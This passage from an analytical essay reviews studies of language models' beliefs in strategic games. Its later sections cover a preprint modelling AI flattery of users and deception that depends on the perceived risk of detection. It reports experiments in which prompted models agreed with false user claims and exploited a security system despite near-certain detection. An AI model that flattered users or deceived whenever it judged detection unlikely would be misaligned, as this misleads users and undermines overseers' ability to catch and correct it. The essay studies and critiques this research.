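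| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1 | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 |

Against copies of themselves, all eight models played the equilibrium. Some gave reasons for their view of other language models. A model might argue, for example, that language models learn from human writing and so probably reason one step further than people do. Because the prompts described the levels of reasoning, the experiment shows how many steps the models thought appropriate. It doesn't show whether they would have reasoned in steps without the hint.

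Models, like people, can lose this game by overestimating how many steps ahead others reason. In the two-thirds version, DeepSeek V3 usually stops at level 4 and picks 9.9, which is right if people average 14.8. If people take only one step and average 33.3, the winning number is 22.2, and the model misses it by 12.3. Its choice is still a best response to its belief about people. Five of the eight models usually chose level 2 against people, which would be right in this case.

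We cannot tell from these experiments which models had accurate beliefs about people, because no people played the number game against them. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli compare the models' money requests with those of human players in an earlier experiment and find large differences. But these differences do not show that the models' beliefs were wrong, because a model playing against people should respond to what they do, which may mean choosing differently from them.

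The table also suggests that a model's view of people may vary between versions of the same game. OpenAI's o3-mini usually reasoned nine steps ahead of people in one version and two steps ahead in the other. The versions have different numbers and instructions, but neither gives any reason to think that the people are cleverer than in the other.

### Rules of thumb in a game without an obvious answer

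In the money game, reasoning step by step never settles on a number, but the game has a Nash equilibrium in which players choose at random. They ask for 20 shekels 5 per cent of the time, 19 shekels 10 per cent, 18 shekels 15 per cent, 17 shekels 20 per cent, and 16 or 15 shekels 25 per cent each. Each of these requests earns 20 shekels on average. For example, a player who asks for 17 shekels gets 17 plus a 15 per cent chance of 20 more.

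Against opponents described as experts, several models chose requests from this range, but they settled on one or a few requests instead of spreading their choices as the equilibrium requires. This held even when Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The reason given in one o3-mini answer is that all six requests earn the same, so the lowest, 15, is the natural choice. Other models did not work out the equilibrium and picked a number at the end of the range or one that stood out in some other way. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe these as stable rules of thumb that differ between models and from known human biases.

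Always asking for 15 earns as much as any other request against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. It becomes costly against an opponent who can predict it, who then asks for 14 and receives 34, while the model gets only 15. An assessor who tests the model only against an equilibrium player would miss this weakness.

### Do choices fit stated beliefs?

Telling a model what to believe shows whether it can act on a belief, but not whether it acts on the beliefs it already has. To test that, researchers compare its stated beliefs with its choices, as in the experiments with people. Researchers usually assume that human subjects want more money, but it is less clear what payoff to assume for a language model.

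In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave several families of language models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of an illness. In a separate session, they asked the same model to decide what to do about the same patient. This tests whether the stated probability contains everything the model knows about the illness. If it does, the model's decision should tell us nothing more about who is ill.

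Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. It treats 40 patients, of whom 18 (45 per cent) are ill, and leaves 60 untreated, of whom 12 (20 per cent) are ill. The model's decisions separate ill patients from healthy ones better than its stated probabilities do, so it must have used information that is missing from those probabilities.

Yamin and colleagues found such gaps, but they were fairly small for the strongest models. An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass the test, so they also require that, as the stated probability of illness rises, the model shifts towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill.

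The approach could help explain why an agent fails. Yamin and colleagues mention medical agents that ask patients too few questions. Such an agent may be too sure of its diagnosis or reluctant to bother the patient. A developer with a reliable measure of the agent's beliefs can tell which problem to correct.

A more recent paper asks whether one belief can account for a model's answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September, tested language models with a wide range of abilities. The models had to judge whether patients had kidney disease, who was the hidden villain in the party game Werewolf, and how social science experiments had turned out. For each of 500 cases in each area, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then inferred a single number z for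 each case, the model's degree of belief, and assumed that its chance P of taking an action follows

ln( P/(1 − P) ) = α + β × ln( z/(1 − z) ).

β measures how sharply the choice responds to the belief, and α and β together set the belief at which the model switches from one action to the other. Suppose missing an illness is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. Testing is then worthwhile when the chance of illness is above one third. If a model switches at one third and puts the chance of illness at 50 per cent, it orders the test 67 per cent of the time with a β of 1 and 97 per cent of the time with a β of 5.

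For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. The predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models' choices also tended to follow the inferred belief, but much less closely. Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in a new way, for example as a bet at 2 to 1 instead of a choice between two kinds of error. The strongest models remained predictable, but less capable models' choices became considerably harder to predict.

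These results make it reasonable to treat the strongest models as having beliefs, at least about questions with two possible answers, but they do not show that the beliefs are true. A model that overestimates every patient's health could still be perfectly consistent. In Barkan and colleagues' tests of overconfidence, all the models made approximately rational decisions given their estimates of success, but the decisions turned out badly because the estimates were too high. This is the closest experimental match to the software agent's untested release. Some models decided better once they became less confident, which also suggests that the fault lay mainly in their beliefs.

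### Can quantal response equilibrium measure an AI agent's rationality?

Quantal response equilibrium seems to offer a simpler measure, since its precision parameter describes how reliably a player picks better actions. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) tried to estimate this precision for seven language models, which played 1,855 games in February. They have since withdrawn much of the first version in a published correction.

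Their main evidence comes from a bluffing game. Each player draws a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which of the other player's claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who makes a false accusation loses 2, and the accused gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players with a 1 or a 2 always bluff and the others never do, so two thirds of players with a 3 or less bluff.

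The table shows this bluff rate and the estimated precision for the five models with usable data. The last two columns compare the methods' predictions of new games by the average probability each method assigned to the model's actual choice.

| Model | Bluff rate with a 3 or less | Precision (95% interval) | Prediction from a fixed bluff rate | Prediction from quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
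| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 1.11 (0.93–1.31) | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 0.85 (0.73–1.00) | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.77 (0.70–0.86) | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 0.62 (0.56–0.68) | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 0.53 (0.47–0.58) | 54% | 50% |

(The averages are geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods that Pechon-Elkins and Chun report.)

The intervals are narrow, but quantal response equilibrium did hardly better than a coin toss at predicting whether a model would bluff. Predictions that assumed each model bluffs at its usual rate were more accurate. Claude Haiku bluffed more often with a 3 than with a 1, the reverse of the equilibrium pattern.

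The estimates for the other two models, Kimi K2 and GPT-5-mini, were meaningless. The researchers had limited the length of each answer, and these models often used up the limit on hidden reasoning before they answered. The software then entered a fixed move for them, which happened in 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's turns in the bluffing game and 86 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the fixed move was to defect, so the first version of the paper wrongly described Kimi K2 as timing its defections strategically.

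Even a real answer does not measure precision alone, because errors about the models' beliefs also affect the estimate. Pechon-Elkins and Chun assumed that every model starts by expecting a challenge 40 per cent of the time and then revises this figure by a fixed rule, rather than asking the models how likely they thought a challenge was. They also kept their first version's payoff formula, which does not match the game the models played.

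A wrong assumption about a player's beliefs can distort the estimate of its precision. Suppose a player with a 2 can either tell the truth or claim a 6. By their formula, bluffing is better by 0.96 if the chance of a challenge is 40 per cent. If the player has a precision of 1 but thinks the chance is 45 per cent, it sees an advantage of only 0.33 and bluffs less often. A researcher who assumes 40 per cent will mistake this for careless choice and estimate a precision of 0.33/0.96, or 0.34. If the player thinks the chance is 60 per cent, telling the truth looks better to it by 1.56. The best-fitting precision would then be negative, which the method does not allow, so the estimate is 0, as it would be for a player that chooses at random, even though this player consistently acts on its belief.

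Something similar seems to have happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The estimated precision was 0 for all six models with usable data, with upper limits of 0.002 or less. A precision of 0 implies random choice, yet GPT-4o-mini cooperated 99.5 per cent of the time. The payoff formula mostly favours defection, so it cannot explain steady cooperation at any precision above zero. The models may have expected cooperation to raise their payoffs in later rounds, or had some other goal. The intervals around the estimates do not account for such errors, since they cover only the variation between samples of games.

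The measurements also depend on wording. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game more formally, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8 to 67 per cent, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59 per cent. They warn that the new wording also made the range of possible claims more obvious. They now treat precision as a summary of a model's behaviour in one game and do not claim that it measures rationality.

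### Which belief drives the choice?

A researcher could improve these estimates by asking the models what they expect and using their answers in the formula. This works only if those answers reflect the beliefs behind the models' choices. Smolin and Wilder found encouraging evidence that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs inferred from all their answers, especially for capable models.

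However, the belief a model states can depend on when it is asked. Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about a case for a while, then continued from that point in several separate copies and asked each copy for its belief. They found that beliefs changed considerably during reasoning. A probability that a model states immediately may therefore differ from the one it acts on after long thought, much as Wolff and Folli's participants gave different answers a few seconds apart. To avoid this problem, a researcher can let the model reason, copy the session, and then ask one copy for its belief and let another choose. This measures the belief after the reasoning without influencing the choice.

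Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's data give several reasons for caution in inferring a model's beliefs from this text, known as a reasoning trace. In the number game, o3-mini's written reasoning had about three steps on average, although its most common number was nine levels deep. Claude chose 3,650 in two traces but called it level 3 in one and level 2 in the other. DeepSeek V3 mentioned Nash equilibrium in 466 of 500 traces from the money game, and in 363 of these it asked for an amount that the equilibrium never uses. It may have failed to act on what it knew, or it may have mentioned the equilibrium in order to reject it, for instance because it expected people to play differently. Asking for written steps also had a small but consistent effect on how deeply the models reasoned.

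Changing the situation is a better way to check a trace. If a model picks 22.2 in the two-thirds game because it believes that people reason only one step ahead, as written in its trace, it should pick a lower number against players who reason further. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli replaced people with experts in this game, all eight models moved to a deeper level of reasoning. This supports the explanation in the traces, but it does not show that the models judged either group correctly.

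## Can wrong beliefs explain why AI systems flatter users or deceive them?

Language models sometimes agree with users who are plainly wrong, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. The usual explanation is that people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models to produce highly rated answers. Xu and colleagues offer another explanation in *Epistemic Traps*, a January 2026 preprint. They argue that a model may flatter because it misunderstands what people approve of, and may keep flattering even when honesty would earn more approval. Similarly, they argue that a model may deceive because it misjudges the risk of being caught. The preprint is the most direct attempt so far to apply Berk-Nash equilibrium and Berk-Nash rationalizability to AI.

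### An agent that confuses approval with agreement

In the flattery model, a user states a false belief, and the agent either agrees with it or corrects it. The agent receives 1 if the user approves of the reply and 0 otherwise. Let a be the true probability that users approve of agreement, and c the true probability that they approve of a correction.

The agent knows neither number. It assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability t, they approve of corrections with probability 1 − t. It can learn how often users approve of agreement, but its model rules out users who approve of most replies of both kinds, or few of either. Its subjective model is therefore misspecified unless a and c add up to 1.

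We can find the best-fitting t by counting. An approved agreement and a rejected correction both look to the agent like evidence that users want agreement, and it expects such evidence with probability t whichever reply it gives. The best-fitting t is therefore the share of replies that produce this evidence. If the agent agrees in a share x of its replies, then

t = x × a + (1 − x) × (1 − c).

Agreement is its best response when t is above one half, and correction when t is below one half.

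Suppose users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections. An agent that always agrees arrives at a t of 0.6, so it believes that users would approve of only 40 per cent of corrections. It keeps agreeing and gets 0.2 fewer approvals per reply than it would by correcting. An agent that always corrects arrives at a t of 0.2 and keeps correcting. If an agent agrees in a share x of its replies, t is 0.2 + 0.4x, which is above one half when x is above 0.75. An agent that flatters users in more than 75 per cent of its replies will therefore keep doing so, although honesty would win more approval.

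More generally, an agent that always gives the same reply will stick to it if users approve of that reply more than half the time, because it infers that they would approve of the other reply less than half the time. This produces four regions:

| True approval of agreement and correction | An agent that always agrees | An agent that always corrects | Long-run behaviour | With correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
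| 80% and 20% | Continues | Switches | Agrees | Agrees |
| 20% and 80% | Switches | Continues | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% and 80% | Continues | Continues | Depends on where it starts | Corrects |
| 30% and 40% | Switches | Switches | Keeps switching | Corrects |

The last region has no equilibrium in which the agent always takes the same action. Xu and colleagues count only equilibria of that kind, so they say the region has none. If the agent can mix actions, as Esponda and Pouzo allow, agreeing one time in three is an equilibrium. The best-fitting t is then 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between agreeing and correcting. Like the monopolist, an agent that learns from its whole record keeps switching, but the proportion of replies in which it agrees approaches one third. It wins approval for 37 per cent of its replies, compared with the 40 per cent it would win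 by always correcting.

### When does the wrong belief make a difference?

An agent with correct beliefs agrees when a is greater than c and corrects when c is greater than a, so it too will flatter where flattery earns more approval. Xu and colleagues treat this case as realistic, saying that human ratings often favour agreement. If so, a flattering agent may understand its situation perfectly. The fault lies in making approval its goal, and better beliefs about approval would not make it honest.

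The wrong belief matters when users approve of both replies more than half the time, or of both less than half the time. Xu and colleagues stress that the agent may then flatter even though honesty would get more approval. But the wrong belief can also keep an agent honest when flattery would get more approval. Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of agreements and 60 per cent of corrections. An agent that knows this always flatters, but one with the wrong model keeps correcting as long as corrections make up more than 75 per cent of its replies.

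Self-sustaining flattery doesn't require a misspecified model either. Another agent might treat the two approval rates as independent but start out convinced that users dislike corrections. Like the commuter who never tries the back road, it never corrects anyone and so never learns that it is wrong.

An observer cannot tell these agents apart while they flatter all the time. The agent with the wrong model expects 60 per cent approval and gets it, so its belief passes even the stricter test in Formenti's definition of equilibrium, which requires a belief to match everything the agent observes. A developer could tell them apart by making each agent correct users in 10 per cent of its replies. The agent with independent rates would learn that users approve of 80 per cent of its corrections and switch to honesty. The agent with the wrong model would estimate t at 0.56 and keep agreeing, although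 it would expect approval for 44 per cent of its corrections and get it for 80 per cent.

Xu and colleagues extend their result to a mixture of prompts by applying it to each prompt separately, which assumes that the agent learns a separate t for each. An agent that lumps prompts together could do worse. Suppose half of all prompts concern facts, where users approve of 20 per cent of agreements and 90 per cent of corrections. The other half concern the user's own writing, where they approve of 90 per cent of agreements and 30 per cent of corrections. With a separate t for each kind, the agent would correct factual errors and praise the writing. With a single t, an agent that always agrees would receive 55 per cent approval overall, so it would keep agreeing about facts too.

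### Fluent but false answers

Xu and colleagues use the same equations to model hallucination, a language model's confident assertion of something false. The agent chooses between a fluent false answer and a true one that may be less fluent or admit uncertainty. A reward model, a program that scores answers during training in place of people, rewards each kind of answer with some probability, and the agent again assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. The agent is certain to end up truthful only if the reward model rewards more than half of true answers and less than half of false ones.

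The analogy works only if the agent knows which answer is false. It fits an agent that bluffs because it doesn't know the answer, but an agent that believes its false answer never faces this choice. Evidence that language models overestimate their accuracy suggests that many hallucinations are false answers the model believes. Xu and colleagues also present their flattery experiment as a test of hallucination, but it involved only users who stated false beliefs.

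### Deception and the risk of detection

In the deception model, the agent receives 100 if it deceives and escapes detection, −100 if someone detects the deception, and 10 if it is honest. (These are the numbers from the experiment; the theory covers any payoffs in the same order.) If the chance of detection is p, deception has an expected payoff of

100 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 100 − 200p,

which equals the 10 from honesty when p is 0.45. Xu and colleagues call this the critical risk. They assume that the true risk is higher, so honesty is objectively better.

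The agent knows the payoffs, but it can consider only a certain range of risk levels. The table gives an example of each of the three cases, with a true risk of 0.8.

| Risks the agent can entertain | Best-fitting risk after many deceptions | Equilibrium | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | Deceive | Deceive |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | Be honest | Both |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | Be honest | Be honest |

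The agent that cannot imagine a risk above 0.1 is in the same position as the software agent with its untested releases. It expects 80 from each deception but gets −60 on average, which is 70 less than it would get from honesty. It will not change its mind however many times it is detected.

Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the agent's range of beliefs determines its behaviour, and that raising the true risk of detection cannot reliably make it honest. Those conclusions follow from the model. But they also report that deception does not depend on the size of the penalty, and this does not follow, because the penalty affects the critical risk. If detection cost 1,000 instead of 100, the critical risk would fall from 0.45 to 90/1,100, or about 0.08. The agent that can entertain risks up to 0.1 would then stop deceiving once the evidence had raised its estimate close to 0.1.

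### Would a persistent deceiver learn to stop?

Xu and colleagues call the middle case "brittle alignment". The agent may be honest, but deception is also rationalizable, and they treat deception as something that could persist. Deception survives the elimination procedure because an honest agent collects no evidence about detection, so an optimistic belief about detection fits its record as well as any other. But once the agent acts on that belief, it starts to collect this evidence.

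Suppose that such an agent deceived infinitely often. Each deception would give it new evidence about the risk, and the honest rounds in between would not weaken that evidence. Esponda and Pouzo show that a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the best-fitting descriptions, unless it ruled them out from the start. The agent's estimate would therefore approach the true risk, or the highest risk it considers possible if the true risk is higher. Both are above 0.45, so the agent would stop deceiving, which contradicts the assumption. With probability one, the agent therefore deceives only a finite number of times. Deception is rationalizable for this agent even though it does not last. This is consistent with the theory, because Esponda and Pouzo show only that every lasting action is rationalizable, not that every rationalizable action lasts.

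The agent may learn quickly. Suppose it believes the risk of detection is either 0.1 or 0.6, and gives 0.1 a probability of 90 per cent. Its estimate of the risk is then 0.15, so it deceives. If someone detects its first two deceptions, the estimate rises to 0.30 and then to 0.50, and it stops for good, because honesty brings no new evidence. If the true risk is 0.6, it stops after about five deceptions on average. Learning takes far longer when the true risk is close to the critical one. An agent that has to tell a risk of 0.46 from one of 0.44 may need thousands of deceptions, though it would then lose only 2 from each.

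The argument assumes that the agent remembers all its evidence. An agent that remembers only its last ten rounds will have forgotten every detection after ten honest rounds. If it then returns to its optimistic starting belief, it will deceive again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Xu and colleagues gave the language models in their experiments this kind of memory.

### The flattery experiment

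Xu and colleagues tested six language models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The overview on their project page mentions GPT-4o and GPT-5, but they tested only the smaller versions of these two.

In each round, a user expressed a false belief, for example that the earth is flat, and the language model chose between AGREE and CORRECT. A program then drew a score of 1 (approval) or 0 at random, with a fixed probability of approval for each reply. Xu and colleagues told the models to maximise this "User Satisfaction Score" and to check their history for what earned it. They did not train the models' weights, the internal numbers that determine a network's answers, so the models could learn only from the prompt, which listed the questions, choices and scores of the last ten rounds.

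Xu and colleagues varied the two approval probabilities over a 10 by 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 rounds for each combination. They measured how often the language model agreed in the last ten rounds and how often it switched between replies. The two experiments together comprised more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million rounds. If every language model went through the whole grid for each question, these runs cover only about five questions.

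The results resembled the four regions. When users approved of most corrections and few agreements, all six language models almost always corrected the user. In the opposite case, they almost always agreed. When users approved of both replies often, the amount of flattery varied widely. When users rarely approved of either, the models switched between replies most often. The pattern was similar when Xu and colleagues made the models' output more random.

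### Other explanations for the same pattern

Xu and colleagues take the wide variation as evidence of two equilibria, but they pool many combinations of approval rates within each region. Where both rates are above one half, even an agent that knew the true rates would always agree with the user for some combinations and always correct the user for others, so its flattery would also range from 0 to 100 per cent. Better evidence would be runs with identical approval rates that settle on different replies, including some that stay with the less rewarding reply.

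An agent with no beliefs at all could produce much of the pattern by following a simple rule: repeat a reply that won approval, and switch after one that did not. It abandons agreement with probability 1 − a and correction with probability 1 − c, so in the long run its share of agreements is

(1 − c) / ( (1 − a) + (1 − c) ).

| True approval of agreement and correction | Agreements with the wrong belief | Agreements under the rule | Rounds in which the rule switches |
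|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 100% | 80% | 32% |
| 20% and 80% | 0% | 20% | 32% |
| 60% and 80% | 0% or 100% | 33% | 27% |
| 30% and 40% | 33% | 46% | 65% |

The rule also predicts the most switching where approval is low for both replies. Where approval is high for both, slow switching can look like a permanent choice, because the measurements cover only ten rounds. With 90 per cent approval for each reply, an agent following the rule gives the same reply in all ten rounds 39 per cent of the time. But the rule alone doesn't explain the results, because it predicts too much flattery where honest replies are clearly approved more often. In the second row it predicts 20 per cent, whereas the language models' typical rate in that region was close to zero.

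How often an agent switches could help separate the two explanations. With approval rates of 30 and 40 per cent, an agent that has the wrong belief, remembers everything and chooses at random when the evidence is balanced switches in only about 24 per cent of rounds. It tolerates some disapproval when enough evidence supports its current choice. An agent that follows the rule switches in 65 per cent of rounds. Very frequent switching would therefore be evidence against the wrong-belief explanation, although Xu and colleagues present high switching rates as confirmation of their theory.

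A third explanation involves beliefs but no misspecification. Suppose an agent estimates the two approval rates separately from its last ten rounds, and assumes a rate of 50 per cent for any reply it hasn't tried in that time. If its current reply wins approval more than half the time, it keeps giving that reply. Otherwise it tries the other, and when approval is low for both, it returns to a reply whenever the last ten rounds no longer include it. Apart from chance variation, this agent produces the same four regions, with the same boundaries at one half. Those boundaries are therefore weak evidence that language models confuse approval with agreement.

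Xu and colleagues assume that the confusion comes from the language models' earlier training, but they do not test for it directly. A researcher could test for it by showing a language model ten agreements, nine of which won approval, and asking how often users would approve of corrections. If the language model has the wrong model in its pure form, it should answer 10 per cent. If it treats the two rates as independent, approval of agreements should not affect its answer.

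It is also unclear whether learning from a prompt resembles the training that produces flattery. Xu and colleagues defend their method by citing research in which learning from examples in a prompt works like Bayesian updating. Standard reinforcement learning instead makes replies more common if they score better than the model's average reply. Suppose again that users approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections, and that 95 per cent of replies are agreements. Average approval is then 61 per cent, so corrections score well above average and training should make them more common. Flattery would persist only if corrections were so rare that training hardly ever sampled one. Researchers could test this by training models that start with different amounts of flattery.

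### The deception experiment

The same six language models played a security game with the payoffs given above. They chose between EXPLOIT, the deceptive action, and REPORT, the honest one. The true risk of detection ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each level there were ten runs of 50 rounds, and the language models again saw only the last ten rounds. Xu and colleagues measured the share of exploits in the final 20 rounds under three sets of instructions:

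- **Optimistic.** The language model played a hacker who tests security. It was to put the risk below 10 per cent and rarely revise this estimate, even after failures.
- **Conflicted.** It played an uncertain decision-maker, who was to use the observed frequency of detection but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent.
- **Pessimistic.** It played a cautious security researcher, who was to put the risk above 90 per cent and treat safety as the highest priority.

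The language models exploited almost every time under the optimistic instructions, even when detection was nearly certain, and almost never under the pessimistic ones, even when there was no risk. Under the conflicted instructions, exploits became less frequent as the risk rose, but often continued above the critical risk of 0.45.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a language model's beliefs about risk, rather than the true risk, govern whether it deceives. But the instructions specified the model's estimate of the risk, and the optimistic ones also specified how to treat contrary evidence, so a model that simply follows instructions would behave the same way. The experiment shows that language models can act on a belief assigned to them, as Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also found. It doesn't show that they have such beliefs without instructions, or that evidence could not correct the beliefs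 they do have.

The instructions changed goals as well as beliefs. The pessimistic language model was told to put safety first, which would be enough to explain its behaviour, and a model playing a hacker may assume that its job is to attack. Varying the payoffs could show whether goals or beliefs drive the behaviour. An agent that cares only about its payoff and believes the risk is 10 per cent values an exploit at 80, so it should report if reporting yields more than that. If it believes the risk is 90 per cent, it should exploit if success yields more than 1,000. A language model that ignored such changes would be following its role rather than its estimate of the risk.

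Xu and colleagues attribute the conflicted language models' remaining exploits to optimistic beliefs that the evidence has not eliminated. The models' short memory is a simpler explanation. Suppose an agent has exploited in each of its last ten rounds and estimates the risk of detection from them. If the true risk is 0.5, there is a 38 per cent chance that it was detected four times or fewer, which gives it reason to continue. That chance falls to 17 per cent at a true risk of 0.6 and 5 per cent at 0.7. As the risk rises, small samples therefore produce the same kind of gradual decline in exploits.

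The game is also a doubtful test of deception, because exploiting means trying to get past a security system, which doesn't require the language model to mislead anyone. A model that takes that gamble could still be one that doesn't lie to users. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published reply to the paper and no independent replication of either experiment.

### Is a system safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable?

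Xu and colleagues define a safe AI system as one with no unsafe rationalizable actions. This definition has the advantage of accounting for what an agent will learn from its own behaviour. A check of its current behaviour could miss a system that acts well today but will later learn beliefs that lead it to act badly.

The definition is too strict for some purposes. The agent that can consider risks from 0.1 to 0.6 fails it, even though that agent eventually stops deceiving if it has a full memory. The definition can also be too lenient, because it covers only what an agent does in the long run. Suppose users approve of 30 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections, so that correction is the only rationalizable action. An agent that starts with a t of 0.9, held as firmly as if it had already seen 100 replies, would still flatter users about 200 times before it stopped. This may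 be tolerable for flattery, but an action that does irreversible harm is unacceptable even once.

To apply the definition, an assessor needs to know the true probabilities, the agent's goal and every belief the agent can hold. Xu and colleagues chose all three themselves in their examples. For a real language model, the range of possible beliefs is especially hard to establish, and Vafa and colleagues' planet experiment suggests that a network may not even have one stable model of the world. Xu and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal, "Guaranteed Safe AI" by David Dalrymple and others, arguing that a system can pass verification against a wrong world model. Their own definition is open to a similar objection, because an assessor who is wrong about the environment or the agent's beliefs will compute the wrong set of actions.

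### Restricting what an agent can believe

One way to meet the definition is to change the environment. In the example with approval rates of 60 and 80 per cent, developers could make honesty the only rationalizable action by bringing approval of flattery below 50 per cent. Xu and colleagues consider this fragile, because the agent may later meet users who reward flattery more. They prefer "Subjective Model Engineering", which restricts the agent's beliefs so that the unsafe action can never look worthwhile to it. In the deception model, every level of risk the agent can consider possible must be above the critical level.

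They suggest three methods. Developers could give an agent a separate component for assessing risk, whose estimates cannot fall below a set floor. They could train it on more examples of failure and caution. Or they could find the parts of the network that represent a low risk of detection and remove them. Xu and colleagues tested none of these. They used prompts, which can tell a language model what to believe but do not limit what it can represent.

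A floor also protects against deception only while the payoffs stay within certain limits. A floor of 0.5 is enough when the critical risk is 0.45. But if the payoff from successful deception is 200 instead of 100, the critical risk rises to 190/300, or 0.63, and some beliefs that the floor allows now justify deception. A floor of 0.9 fails once that payoff exceeds 1,000, so developers would have to anticipate the largest payoff from deception that the agent will ever face.

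Deliberately distorting an agent's beliefs also has drawbacks. Suppose a company asks the pessimistic agent to look for holes in its own security. The company wants the exploits and will not punish them, but the agent still expects a penalty, so it settles for 10 when it could have 100. If the software agent could not entertain a failure rate below 0.2, it would never release anything without testing, not even a program that fails 2 per cent of the time and whose release is worth 8. Such an agent would also give false risk estimates to people who rely on them, and it could not learn from experience that they are false.

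With flattery, the better remedy is to widen the agent's model so that it can treat the two approval rates as independent. If the agent also tries both replies often enough, it will learn to correct users whenever corrections earn more approval than flattery, even if users approve of flattery more than half the time.

With deception, the restricted agent is honest only because it expects detection. If developers changed its goals so that it valued successful deception at less than the 10 it gets from honesty, it would have no reason to deceive, even if it were sure to escape detection. They could then leave its estimate of the risk accurate. Neither experiment addresses whether developers can set an agent's goals more reliably than its beliefs.
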